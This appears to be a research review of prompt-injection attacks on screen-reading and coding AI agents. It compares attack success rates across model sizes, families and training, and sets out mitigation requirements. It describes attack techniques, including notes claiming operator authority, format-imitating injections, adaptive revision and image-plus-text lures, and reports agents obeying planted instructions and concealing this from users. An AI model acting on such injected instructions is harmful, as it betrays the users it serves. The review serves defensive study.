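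For a direct test, researchers could fine-tune the four dense Qwen3-VL models on the same screen data, saving copies along the way. They would then test every copy on three versions of the same screens: clean, with random icons and with selected icons. If over-specialisation is the cause, attack-specific errors should grow as training continues, and grow faster in the larger models. A second group of models, trained for just as long on other material, would show whether any further training has the same effect.

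### Planted instructions

The icons contain no instructions, so Yang and colleagues' results mainly concern whether a model can find the right target among distractions, not whether it obeys planted text.

*Harness Matters* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested web agents against attacks, including planted instructions, and paired each attack with a harmless version of the same task to check the agent's competence. A failed attack counted as resistance only if the agent could perform the same interaction when the user asked for it. Otherwise, the case was excluded. Averaged over six agent frameworks, planted instructions succeeded 27.8% of the time against Qwen3-VL 30B-A3B and 29.5% against the larger 235B-A22B. Deceptive page designs succeeded 42.3% and 39.0% of the time, respectively. Both differences could be due to chance, so the larger model showed no clear advantage against either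 kind of attack. The larger model did comply less often with harmful requests from the user (44.7%, against 57.9% for the smaller model).

Two of the six frameworks gave the model only text, so this is not purely a test of screen reading. The check also accounts only for agents too weak to carry out an attack. It doesn't remove cases in which an agent does something unsafe by accident.

Wu and colleagues found that agents often took unsafe actions even without an attack. They tested pages that had the same risky element as the attack pages but no planted instruction or deceptive wording. In one framework, SeeAct, agents took the unsafe action on 50.0% of these pages, compared with 49.4% of the pages with planted instructions. For example, an agent choosing a course might enter credit-card details simply because the page had a field for them. The researchers report this comparison by framework,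 not by model, so it can't show whether the larger Qwen3-VL makes fewer accidental errors and more errors caused by an attacker.

*Readable Before Actionable* (2026) compared attack success rates among text-only models that were highly accurate on clean prompts. Among the Qwen-2.5 models with at least 90% clean accuracy, the rate rose to 47.0% at 7B and then fell to 42.5% at 14B. That small fall is hard to attribute to size, because the researchers compressed the 14B model to fit on their hardware. Llama-3.1-8B, from another developer, had an attack success rate of only 27.1%. Ordinary mistakes can't explain the 15-point gap between it and the 14B Qwen model, since both had perfect accuracy on clean prompts.

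## Whether size or training explains the differences between models

Guo and colleagues call model identity "the weakest determinant" of whether an attack on a phone agent works, because the five models they tested all had attack success rates between 23% and 30%. Studies of other sets of models have found much wider gaps. In a public contest to hijack AI agents, the most vulnerable model's rate was 17 times that of the most resistant one. In a test of robot planning, the highest rate was nearly six times the lowest.

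Most of these gaps are between models from different developers, so they may come from differences in how the models were developed rather than in their size.

### A public contest to hijack agents

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a contest in which 464 people competed for $40,000 in prizes by attacking 13 models. Each of the 41 scenarios gave an agent an ordinary task and the attacker one place to insert text, such as an email, a code comment or an advert on a web page. In eight of the scenarios the agent operated a computer from screenshots. The others involved coding or text-based software tools.

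In most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the agent took a specified harmful action and then hid this from the user in its final message. The organisers gave the models random names for each participant, so nobody could target a particular developer. They also asked for developers' extra filters to be switched off, so the results mostly reflect the models themselves.

Attack success rates ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the computer-use scenarios, the overall rate was 3.13%, with 16.2% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.1% for Claude Opus 4.5. There were only eight of these scenarios, but Gemini 2.5 Pro would still have been the most vulnerable model without them.

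Some models might have looked worse because better attackers chose them. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88% of the activity. To compare the models on equal terms, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 successful attacks on all the models, leaving out the computer-use attacks for models that can't take images. The attacks worked 2.5% of the time on Claude Opus 4.5 and 53% of the time on Qwen3-VL 235B-A22B, the largest member of the family that Guo and colleagues tested.

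This set is somewhat biased against Qwen3-VL, because 276 of the attacks had already worked on it and only 44 had worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But even if all 276 worked again, about 48% of the rest must also have worked on Qwen3-VL. Uneven effort by the attackers can't explain a gap that large.

### Why the contest's rates look so low

The 3.13% is a share of all attempts in the contest, including rough drafts that participants never submitted for judging, so it doesn't show that computer-use agents resist injection far better than the phone agents that Guo and colleagues tested. Contest participants made 271,588 attempts, submitted 67,634 and succeeded with 8,648, which is 3.2% of attempts but 12.8% of submissions.

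Models look more vulnerable when results are counted by scenario instead of by attempt. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted 99.5% of attempts, but at least one attack worked on it in 13 of the 37 scenarios in the main rounds. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed at least once in each of the 37.

The attackers also worked under different conditions. Contestants could see the conversation leading up to the injection, knew exactly which action they had to cause, and could revise their text after seeing the agent's response. Guo and colleagues used AI-written text that nobody revised in response to the target model's behaviour, and even a harmless result such as an unnecessary wait could count as a success. Contestants had better information but a harder goal, so one study's rates can't easily be converted into the other's, and only the gaps between models within each study are informative.

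### More capable models are not reliably safer

Dziemian and colleagues compared each model's attack success rate with its score on GPQA Diamond, a test of difficult science questions. Models with higher scores were attacked successfully slightly less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.31) and could easily be due to chance. The team concludes that a model's family and training recipe matter more than its capability.

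That is plausible, but this correlation is weak evidence for it. With 13 models, the 95% interval runs from about −0.7 to 0.3, so capability could be strongly protective or mildly harmful. The team also points out that Gemini 2.5 Pro and Moonshot's Kimi K2 both score around 85% on GPQA Diamond but had attack success rates of 8.5% and 4.8%. This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because Kimi K2 can't take images and so skipped the computer-use scenarios, where Gemini did worst.

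Comparisons within families are more useful. In the Claude 4.5 family, the rate fell with increasing capability, from 1.3% for Haiku to 1.0% for Sonnet and 0.5% for Opus. Anthropic doesn't publish their sizes, but one would expect this order if larger models resist better. However, these rates differ by less than 1 percentage point, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate is 8 points above Opus's. Among Amazon's models, Nova 2 Lite had a lower rate than the older Nova 1 Premier, the reverse of the expected order if Lite is the smaller model, as its name suggests.

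Nguyen, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *INFUSE*, made a similar comparison with agents that type commands into a terminal. They tested 19 models on 40 tasks and planted 56 attacks in files, program output and other text that the agents read. An attack counted as successful if an AI judge found that it had influenced the agent's actions or decisions. Success rates ranged from 3.2% to 41.9%, and their correlation with scores on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning, was −0.28.

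The lowest of these rates, Claude Sonnet 4.6's 3.2%, is misleading. Nguyen and colleagues warn that a spending limit cut the model's runs short, so the figure should not count as resistance. An automatic check for traces of the attacks, such as changed credentials, gave 11.4% for the same runs. The correlation still includes Sonnet 4.6, presumably one of the more capable of the 16 models, so its artificially low rate probably makes capability look more protective than it is. The correlation also leaves out GPT-5, which completed 92.5% of the tasks when not under attack but had an above-average attack success rate of 26.3%.

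The effect of size in these tests depends on the family:

| Smaller model | ASR | Larger model | ASR | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 18.7% | Gemma 3 27B | 13.8% | −4.9 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 20.9% | Qwen2.5 32B | 25.7% | +4.8 |
| GPT-5-Nano | 8.4% | GPT-5 | 26.3% | +17.9 |

OpenAI does not publish the sizes of its two models, but Nano is the smaller and cheaper one. Its advantage may come partly from being less able to carry out an attack, since it completed only 65% of the ordinary tasks. GPT-5 often treated the planted instruction as a necessary step and carried it out alongside the user's task.

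GPT-5 was among the more resistant models in the public contest, so a model's ranking in one test doesn't necessarily carry over to another. The software around the model matters too. When Nguyen and colleagues repeated 456 successful attacks in two commercial coding agents, keeping the model, task and attack the same, only 22% worked again. Some would probably have failed on any second try, because the team chose only attacks that had already worked once.

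### A robot that reads notes

*Physical Prompt Injection against VLM Planners for Robotic Manipulation* (Samarakoon, Muthugala and colleagues, 2026) gives the most direct reason to suspect that the choice of model matters, because it includes one of the models that Guo and colleagues tested. The researchers photographed a table with fruit, vegetables and three coloured baskets, and asked each VLM to plan how a robot arm should put a fruit in the blue basket. A printed note on the table was meant to change the plan, and an attack counted as successful if the model chose the item and basket that the attacker wanted.

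The team tried 20 notes with three versions of the user's command and three arrangements of the table, and repeated each combination ten times, for a total of 1,800 attacks per model. Replacing the attack with a harmless greeting never produced an attacker's outcome, so ordinary mistakes don't explain the results.

| Model | Mentioned the note | Complied, if it mentioned the note | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
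| GPT-4o | 35.1% | 76.7% | 27.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 52.1% | 56.4% | 29.4% |
| Qwen3-VL 32B | 24.2% | 20.7% | 5.0% |

Samarakoon and colleagues interpret the two middle columns as measures of attention and compliance. On their account, Qwen3-VL 32B notices the notes less often and is less likely to obey one when it does. But the required answer format put the model's explanation after its choice of basket. A model that had chosen the wrong basket would need to cite the note to justify its choice, while one that had read the note and ignored it could leave it out. The mention rate is therefore a poor measure of what a model noticed, and the attack success rates are more reliable.

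The gap is widest for notes that claim to come from an operator, a safety system or some other authority. Depending on the user's command, these notes worked 57% to 80% of the time on GPT-4o and 6% to 13% on Qwen3-VL 32B. But one note claiming an operator's authority worked 80% of the time on average across the three models, so it must have worked on Qwen at least 40% of the time, even if it always worked on the other two.

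Qwen3-VL is not generally more resistant than GPT-4o. In Li and colleagues' smart-glasses study, attacks worked more often on two reasoning versions of Qwen3-VL than on GPT-4o. The Qwen3-VL family did best of three in the robot test but worst when Dziemian and colleagues repeated the contest attacks. Model family alone therefore doesn't determine resistance, because the ranking can change with the model's size, its version and the kind of attack.

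### Why the phone benchmark's range is so narrow

The most likely reason is the choice of models. Three of the five come from one family, and none is a leading commercial model like Claude Opus 4.5. The benchmark covers training recipes from only three developers, too few to show that recipes don't matter.

The attacks may also hide differences between models. Guo and colleagues' system rejected planted text that read as an explicit command, whereas many of the robot notes and contest attacks openly gave orders. If developers train models mainly against obvious takeover attempts, the training should help less against a polite notice that a page is loading. Models with and without such training would then look similar on the phone benchmark.

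Guo and colleagues' results offer a little support for this. Their generic instructions succeeded about twice as often on GPT-4o-mini as on Qwen3-VL 32B, while their tailored attacks succeeded 1.4 times as often. The tailored figures come from only 100 samples, so the smaller ratio could be noise.

*RIPA* (2026), a study of robots controlled by language models, also found that resistance can be specific to one form of attack. An 8B Llama model resisted every attempt that openly told it to override its instructions, but every attempt that used line breaks or imitated the format of a prompt succeeded. All three types succeeded every time against a 70B Llama model. The study tested only one model in each size class, and according to the paper, the effect of size cannot be separated from the effects of family and training. The result therefore shows that a larger model can be more vulnerable,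 but not that size is the reason.

However, mild attacks can reveal differences between models. One of Hu and colleagues' subtle attacks on phone agents worked far more often on Qwen3-VL than on GPT-5.2. This favours the simpler explanation that Guo and colleagues happened to test five similar models.

### Separating size from training

Comparing models of the same size is one way to isolate the effect of training. In Yang and colleagues' tests with planted icons, EvoCUA 32B, a Qwen3-VL model with further training on screens, missed the correct button about as often as the original 2B model. The further training was associated with a loss of accuracy about as large as the gain from 2B to 32B in the original models, although these misses include errors caused by clutter.

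A newer model can also resist attacks better than a larger, older one. In tests by Nguyen and colleagues, attacks succeeded 10.4% of the time against Qwen3 4B, half the rate for the older Qwen2.5 14B. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated the contest attacks, the attacks worked 45% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% of the time on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro. Some of that drop arises because 344 of the attacks had been selected for working on the older model, but without them its rate would still be at least 37%. Newer models are not always safer, since attacks in Cao and colleagues' tests succeeded more often against Claude Sonnet 3.7 than against 3.5. Developers may also change size and training together.

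The effects of size and training are easier to separate when the training specifically targets injection. Nguyen and colleagues tested Llama models of two sizes, with and without Meta-SecAlign, which trains a model to ignore instructions in untrusted data. They tested each model on the same 400 combinations of task and attack.

| Llama model | ASR without injection training | ASR with injection training | Change in points |
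|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 25.8% | 11.5% | −14.3 |
| 70B | 29.6% | 7.8% | −21.8 |

The training cut the rate by more than half at both sizes. The larger model did about 4 points worse than the smaller one without the training and about 4 points better with it, but either difference could be due to chance. At least in this test, training mattered much more than a nearly ninefold increase in size. The larger model may also have gained more from the training, but the evidence for that is borderline.

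This comparison comes close to the experiment needed to separate the effects of size and training, but the agents read text instead of screenshots, and the two Llama models come from different releases (3.1 and 3.3). In *TRACER*, Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas (2026) also trained models of two sizes to resist injection, using maths problems in text. They counted an attack as successful if it made a model give a wrong answer to a problem it had previously solved. The average success rate was 9.4% for a 7B model and 13.9% for the best 3B model, but the two had different training schedules, so the gap doesn't isolate the effect of size.

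Training may make up for a very large difference in size. In *SecPO*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained a 27B Qwen model against injection and found that it was as secure as GPT-5.5, which they estimate to be at least 100 times larger. *RAISED* (2026), which presents another method of training against injection, notes that Qwen3.8-27B has low attack success rates on two benchmarks even without added defence.

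An experiment with the four dense Qwen3-VL models, from 2B to 32B, would settle whether size or training explains the differences between screen-reading agents. Researchers would give one copy of each model the same training against injection and another copy an equal amount of ordinary training as a control, then test all eight on the same clean and attacked screens. The attacks should include both open commands and mild lures, and some should differ from anything in the training.

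If size and training act separately, the injection training should lower the success rate by a similar proportion at every size, and the larger models should keep their advantage. If larger models resist better only because their developers trained them differently, the gap between sizes should shrink once all the models have had the same injection training. The gap might not disappear, because Alibaba used distillation for its smaller models and the new training would not undo that. Removing that difference would require training all four sizes the same way from the start, which is much more expensive.

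## Whether the gain survives attackers who retry and adapt

Guo and colleagues showed each planted text to each model once and did not rewrite the texts that failed. Their attack success rates, 28.9% for Qwen3-VL 8B and 23.0% for 32B, therefore measure how often an attack written without feedback works the first time an agent sees it. Real attackers can put the same text on many pages so that an agent sees it repeatedly. They can also practise on a copy of the model and rewrite whatever fails.

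### Repeated exposure

If an attack succeeds with probability *p* each time, and the exposures are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* exposures is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

| Exposures | 8B fails at least once | 32B fails at least once | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 28.9% | 23.0% | 6 |
| 3 | 64% | 54% | 10 |
| 5 | 82% | 73% | 9 |
| 10 | 97% | 93% | 4 |
| 20 | 99.9% | 99.5% | under 1 |

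With repeated exposures, the gap between the two models' chances of failing at least once widens at first, then closes as both become almost certain to fail. The 8B model reaches a 50% chance of failing after about 2.0 exposures and the 32B model after about 2.7. At any level of risk, an attacker needs about 30% more exposures to get the same result from the larger model. An attacker who can post the same review under many products can easily get those extra exposures.

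The chance of at least one successful attack matters most when a single success does lasting damage. For a nuisance such as unnecessary waiting, the total number of failures matters more, and the larger model keeps its full advantage by that measure. Over ten exposures, it fails 2.3 times on average and the 8B model fails 2.9 times, whether or not the exposures are independent.

The larger model's advantage also lasts longer against attacks that rarely work. At the benchmark's success rates for permission requests (19% against the 8B model and 8% against the 32B), the 8B model has an even chance of being fooled at least once after about three exposures, and the 32B model after about eight. For lures that make the agent wait, that chance exceeds 99% for both models after five exposures.

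### Why the formula overstates the risk

The exposures would be independent if each were a random draw from the benchmark's mix of apps, aims and wordings. In use, an agent tends to work in the same few apps for the same person, and it may meet the same text repeatedly. A model that ignored a review yesterday will probably ignore it today. In the extreme case, 28.9% of the texts would always fool the 8B model and the rest never would. An attacker who showed it one text ten times would then succeed 28.9% of the time, rather than the 97% expected if the exposures were independent.

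Published results for Anthropic's Claude models show how large this error can be. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic's safety report on the model, gives the chance that an attacker succeeds within 1, 10 or 15 attempts in a test by the security firm Gray Swan. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports an earlier Gray Swan test with up to 100 attempts. VentureBeat gives figures for Opus 4.6 operating a screen, and *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on another Anthropic system card, covers Mythos Preview.

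| Claude model | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts | Success predicted by the formula | Success measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 5 | 0.4% | 15 | 5.8% | 4.8% |
| Fable 5 | 0.6% | 15 | 8.6% | 6.5% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Mythos Preview | 0.6% | 100 | 45% | 4.8% |
| Opus 4.6, operating a screen | 17.8% | 200 | nearly 100% | 78.6% |

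The formula is fairly accurate for 10 or 15 attempts but badly wrong for 100 or more. Scenarios probably differ a lot in difficulty, so attackers succeed quickly in the easy ones and use their remaining attempts on ones where almost every attack fails.

Differences in difficulty also affect the comparison between model sizes. Suppose an attacker picks one of the eleven aims in Guo and colleagues' benchmark at random and sticks to it. Applying the formula to each aim separately and averaging gives 87% for the 8B model and 78% for the 32B model after ten exposures. Assuming independence therefore overstates the danger for both models and understates the larger model's advantage, which is 9 points here instead of 4.

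Both calculations assume the attacker learns nothing from failure. An attacker who drops the texts that fail and improves the ones that nearly work will raise *p* over time, so the formula can understate the risk.

### Attackers who revise their text

*Repeat-After-Me* measured how much an attacker gains by learning from failure. Each scenario had 100 tasks in which a user asked a real question about an image of a document, and the attacker's text in the image had to compete with that question. In one scenario, an attack succeeded only if the model called the software tool the attacker wanted, with the exact details. The researchers tried plain injected instructions, modelled on those of Cao and colleagues, and an adaptive attack, in which they used the model's replies to revise the injected text, with up to 1,600 attempts per task in 50 rounds.

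| Model | ASR, plain instructions | ASR, adaptive attack | Median rounds needed, when successful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0% | 47% | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9% | 47% | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18% | 85% | 1 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 1% | 85% | 3 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 24% | 96% | 12 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0% | 100% | 1 |

Qwen3-VL-32B looked as safe as Claude Opus 4.7 and safer than GPT-5.5 when attacked with plain instructions, but it was the most vulnerable of the six models under the adaptive attack. Someone choosing a model from the plain-attack results would have underestimated every model's risk and ranked the models incorrectly.

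The 0% for Qwen3-VL-32B probably didn't reflect much resistance. In a second scenario, the attacker wanted private data that the model had been instructed to protect, and plain instructions succeeded 53% of the time. The model seems to follow planted text but to be unable, or less likely, to turn it into an exact tool call. Against the three commercial models in this scenario, plain instructions succeeded 0% of the time and the adaptive attack succeeded between 90% and 99% of the time.

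Revision explains only part of the increase, because the adaptive attack also started from different text. Before any revision, that text worked 41% of the time on Qwen3-VL-32B, but only 4% on Claude Opus 4.7 and 6% on GPT-5.5. A better first attempt was therefore often enough against the Qwen model, but the attacker usually needed many attempts to succeed against the other two, which were the most resistant models.

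Attackers on a real phone would usually succeed less often than this, because the researchers could see the model's replies and knew the user's question. When they moved successful text to a different document with a different question, the success rate fell from 47% to 30% for GPT-5.5 and from 85% to 56% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Text they tuned against Claude Opus 4.7 worked 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. Even these reused attacks succeeded at least twice as often as plain instructions.

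The rate against GPT-5.5 also fell from 47% to 14% or less when the researchers put the text in less favourable parts of the image. Someone writing a product review can't choose where it appears on the screen. The researchers expect lower rates when the image arrives as a tool result instead of in the user's part of the input, because models learn to trust tool results less.

On the other hand, an attacker can make thousands of attempts on a private copy of an open-weight model like Qwen3-VL, where nobody will notice the failures. Only the final version of the attack then has to work on the victim's phone.

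Persistent attackers can also add images to their text. The researchers simulated OpenClaw, an AI agent, in a chat channel where a stranger could send it messages and images. Text alone never succeeded against GPT-5.5, even after extensive revision, but text combined with an adapted image succeeded 90% of the time.

### What adaptive attacks imply about size

*Repeat-After-Me* shows that a low attack success rate on a fixed set of attacks can be misleading. It is not evidence that size has no effect, because it did not compare sizes within a family. Its two Qwen models come from different generations, and the smaller, newer one did slightly better under the adaptive attack.

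The 32B model's rate was 100% in that scenario, so Qwen3-VL 8B could not have had a higher one. The larger model's only possible advantage was to require more rounds of attack, but half of the successful attacks on it needed just one. A difference between sizes might still appear if the attacker had ten attempts instead of 1,600.

The closest evidence from within the Qwen family is Yang and colleagues' test with planted icons. The 32B model kept a 6-point lead over the 8B model through up to 15 tries, and about half of that lead was specific to the attack. But the search had adapted the icons to a different model. A search aimed at each Qwen model separately would probably raise both models' rates, and could widen or close the gap.

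Researchers could test this by running the same adaptive attack on all four dense Qwen3-VL models and reporting the success rate after each number of attempts. If the 32B model takes ten times as many attempts to mislead as the 8B model, it offers real protection against attackers who can't practise in private, but if it takes only 30% more, as in the simple calculation above, it offers very little.

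### Anthropic's results by number of attempts

Most published rates by number of attempts are for Claude models. After Anthropic released its system card for Opus 4.6 in February 2026, VentureBeat described the company as the only developer that publishes such numbers.

The results in the Fable 5.1 card come from 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks, which Gray Swan took from public contests like the one Dziemian and colleagues describe. Within 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1, compared with 4.8% for Opus 5 and 6.5% for Fable 5. Fable 5.1 was most vulnerable when it operated a graphical interface, where the rate was 4.1%, compared with 0.3% in coding and zero with other software tools. The most resistant model from another developer, Google's Gemini 3.7 Flash, had an overall rate of 9.2%, and most of the others were between 24% and 53%.

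Anthropic turned off its dedicated injection safeguards for this test but left on its filters for dangerous cyber and biology content. When those filters were triggered, the older Opus 4.8 answered instead of Fable 5.1. This happened in 23% of all runs but in fewer than 10% of the screen-based ones, so the 4.1% mostly reflects Fable 5.1.

These attackers could retry but not adapt, because Gray Swan drew the attacks from a fixed set that contestants had written against other models. Anthropic reports results only for models that contestants did not target, because targeted models typically do worse. Adding new attacks can also change the results quickly. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Opus 5 had a rate of 2.0% after 15 attempts on an earlier version of the benchmark. On the September version, which had nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks,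 its rate was 4.8%, though the setup had also changed in other ways.

The same article reports that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own software, but a true failure rate of about 2% could still produce no failures in that many scenarios. For the browser tests of Fable 5.1, Anthropic reused attacks that it first developed against Opus 4.7. It warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give "a false sense of security".

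Safeguards help, but persistent attackers can still get through. When Opus 4.6 was operating a screen, the attack success rate after 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In a restricted coding environment, the same model resisted all 200 attempts even without safeguards. Anthropic notes that its adaptive tests favour attackers, who can optimise against the test scenarios. In practice, attackers usually don't know how the target agent is set up, and repeated attempts make them easier to detect.

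### Tiers and generations

Anthropic offers each generation of its models in tiers, from Haiku, the budget tier, up through Sonnet, Opus and Fable. If higher tiers are larger, comparing them gives some indication of whether size helps.

| Test | Haiku | Sonnet | Opus | Fable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 generation, browser use, no safeguards | 12.0% | 13.8% | 8.0% | n/a |
| 4.5 generation, browser use, improved safeguards | 2.4% | 1.9% | 1.4% | n/a |
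| 4.6 generation, computer use, one attempt | n/a | 12.0% | 17.8% | n/a |
| 5 generation, Gray Swan test, 15 attempts | n/a | n/a | 4.8% | 6.5% |

Anthropic produced the browser figures by giving an adaptive attacker 100 attempts in each environment. They are the share of individual attacks that succeeded, not the chance that at least one did, so they look low beside the 200-attempt figures for Opus 4.6.

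Opus was clearly the most resistant model in the 4.5 generation, as it was in the public contest. Haiku and Sonnet were close, with Haiku slightly ahead without safeguards and Sonnet slightly ahead in the contest. In the 4.6 generation, Opus was less resistant than Sonnet when operating a computer. Letting the models reason at length first lowered both rates by about 2 points but didn't change that order. Fable 5 was also less resistant than Opus 5, perhaps because Opus 5 was released later. A higher tier therefore doesn't reliably mean greater resistance, even within one company's generation of models.

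The safeguards had a larger and more consistent effect than the choice of tier. They cut the browser rates by 80% to 86%, and Haiku 4.5 with the improved safeguards was much safer than Opus 4.5 without any.

Updating a model within a tier can also have a large effect, as with the drop from 6.5% for Fable 5 to 1.0% for Fable 5.1. But newer models don't always do better. Mythos 5, which is the same model as Fable 5 with fewer restrictions, scored between two older models, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview, on Anthropic's coding and computer-use safety tests.

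More recently, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 reports that the model did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every injection test, though it was more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that it costs 40% less to run than Opus 5 on typical workloads. Cost is only a rough guide to size, but the gain in resistance evidently didn't require a more expensive model. Pogorelec's *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports that Haiku 5.5, a budget model designed for quick, repetitive work, has also improved.

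## What a mitigation inside the model would have to achieve

A model-side mitigation changes the model itself, through training or by altering its computation, rather than adding a filter or permission system around it. Anthropic's recent releases suggest that better training can lower attack success rates without a larger or more expensive model. Besides lowering the average rate on a benchmark, a mitigation has to leave the agent able to use the on-screen text it needs for its task. An agent that ignored all text on the screen would never fall for a planted review, but it also couldn't log in or save a file.

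### How low the rate has to go

Suppose an agent will meet 1,000 attacked screens, and its owner accepts a 1% chance that any of the attacks succeeds. If the exposures are independent, the success rate *p* must satisfy

$$1-(1-p)^{1000} < 0.01 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p < 1-0.99^{1/1000} \approx 0.00001$$

That is about 0.001%, or one success per 100,000 attacked screens. The rate for Qwen3-VL 32B on Guo and colleagues' phone benchmark, 23.0%, is about 23,000 times that limit. Even a rate of 0.1% would leave a 63% chance of at least one success. The true requirement is probably looser because real exposures aren't independent. An owner can also tolerate far more unnecessary waiting than leaked data. But neither point brings the acceptable rate for harmful actions anywhere near 23%.

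Adding parameters looks like a hopeless way to reach such a target. Between 8B and 32B, which is two doublings, the success rate fell from 28.9% to 23.0%, a factor of about 0.89 per doubling. If that factor stayed constant, the number of further doublings needed to reach even 1% would be

$$\frac{\ln(0.01/0.230)}{\ln(0.892)} \approx 27$$

A model that size would have more than 100 million times the parameters of the 32B model. Reaching 0.001% would take about 88 doublings.

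This calculation uses only two points, which fit many curves, so it is not a forecast. If the rate fell in a straight line, by 3 percentage points per doubling, it would reach 1% after seven or eight doublings and then go below zero, which is impossible. If it instead fell by a constant factor, the uncertainty in the gap between the models (2.5 to 9 points, from the comparison across apps) would put the number of doublings between 16 and 72. Developers also change their training as they build larger models. Still, every version of the calculation requires a model well over 100 times larger to reach 1%, a rate that is 1,000 times too high.

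### Five requirements

*RAISED*, which presents a method of training against injection, gives a useful definition of the ideal. Let *c* be everything the agent has seen without an injection, *c̃* the same material with one, and *B* the distribution of what happens next, in terms of whether the user's task and the attacker's task succeed. The goal is

$$B_{\text{mitigated}}(\tilde{c}) = B_{\text{original}}(c)$$

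The mitigated model should do as well under attack as the original model did without an attack. The attack's success rate doesn't have to fall to zero, because on Guo and colleagues' benchmark a model with a vague goal will sometimes tap the planted item by coincidence, and a mitigation can't be expected to remove those taps.

The equation has to hold for every attack, including the most effective kind, those that look perfectly authentic, and any that an attacker develops after seeing the mitigation. Genuine login and save dialogs are part of the clean screen, so the model must keep responding to them. The mitigation also must not make the model worse when there is no attack.

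| Requirement | Test | Illustrative pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Resist the worst attack intent in the worst app | Report every combination of intent and app separately | Upper confidence limit below 1% for each harmful intent |
| Resist adaptive attacks | Run a new search against the mitigated model and report success by number of attempts | No success on 300 separate tasks |
| Keep clean accuracy | Run the same clean screens before and after the mitigation | A loss of at most 0.5 points per step |
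| Keep obeying genuine prompts | Show the same wording once in an app's dialog and once in a stranger's post | Correct action on both screens of a pair |
| Not rely on the injection looking fake | Show the same planted text in crude and polished forms, and insert harmless text in the same way | Similar resistance to both forms, with no distrust of the harmless text |

Meeting these pass marks is only a first step, because the 0.001% target is far below what existing benchmarks can measure. If *n* independent attacks all fail, the 95% upper limit on the true success rate is about 3/*n*, so confirming a rate below 0.001% would take about 300,000 independent attacks with no successes. Guo and colleagues' 1,111 samples could at best show a rate below about 0.3%, and the limit would be higher after accounting for the screenshots they share.

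### The worst case can hide in an average

The phone benchmark has almost the same number of samples for each of eleven attack intents. If a mitigation stopped every attack on Qwen3-VL 32B except the link lures, the overall attack success rate would fall from 23% to about 3%. But attackers could switch to link lures, which would still succeed 34% of the time.

Attacks on the 32B model succeed most often for the waiting intent, at 62%, and in the Amazon app, at 39%. The rate for a particular intent in a particular app could be higher, but the benchmark is too small to measure it. Ten apps and eleven intents make 110 combinations, with an average of only ten samples each. Even if all ten attacks failed, the true success rate could still be as high as 26%. Getting the upper limit on that rate below 1% takes about 300 attacks per combination, or 33,000 in total, preferably on many different screenshots.

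Reporting the worst of 110 noisy rates also tends to overstate the true rate, since the highest one is likely to be partly due to chance. Researchers can avoid this by using half of the data to find the worst combination and the other half to measure its rate.

### Why appearance is a poor guide

A model might learn to distrust text that looks pasted in, with the wrong font or poor alignment. This would work against some benchmark attacks. But when a real attacker posts a review through a shopping app, the app displays it in the correct style.

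Appearance also seems to be a poor guide to whether an attack will succeed. Guo and colleagues had an AI judge rate how realistic the screenshots looked, and found almost no correlation between the ratings and how many of the five models each attack fooled (ρ = −0.03). Attacks that fooled at least three models had the same average rating as attacks that fooled at most one, 4.29 out of 5.

The realism ratings are noisy, which pulls any correlation towards zero. Three human raters agreed only weakly with each other (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), and the AI judge's ratings correlated weakly with theirs. Realism may therefore have some effect, but the result doesn't support the idea that spotting fakes would stop the most effective attacks.

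In a more direct test, the team used Qwen3-VL 8B as a classifier and instructed it to judge authenticity by fonts, colours, alignment and similar details. It flagged 58.7% of the attacks overall but also 36.5% of the clean screens. Requiring much higher confidence lowered these figures to 47.2% and 33.3%, so the model was often wrong even when its confidence was high.

If one screen in 1,000 contained an attack, this classifier would raise about 620 false alarms for every attack it caught. A mitigation that taught an agent to use the same visual clues would presumably have a similar problem. A larger model might judge authenticity better, but Guo and colleagues tested only an 8B model. Better visual judgment also wouldn't help when the planted text is a real review.

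### Training against text attacks

Chen and colleagues, who developed SecPO, report the strongest result for a trained defence against visual injection. In their method, the software puts the user's request and untrusted data in separate, labelled parts of the model's input, and training teaches the model to take instructions only from the user's part.

The training set has 19,157 examples, all of them text. Each contains a user's request, some data with an injected instruction, a good answer that does the user's task and a bad answer that does the attacker's. Preference training then makes the good answer more likely relative to the bad one. The usual form, direct preference optimisation (DPO), also keeps the new model close to the original model's behaviour on the same input. Chen and colleagues argue that this is a mistake here, because the original model obeys injections. SecPO compares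 the new model with the original model's behaviour on the clean input instead:

$$r(y) = \ln \frac{P_{\text{new}}(y \mid \text{injected})}{P_{\text{old}}(y \mid \text{clean})} \qquad\quad \text{loss} = -\ln \sigma\big(\beta\,[r(\text{good}) - r(\text{bad})]\big)$$

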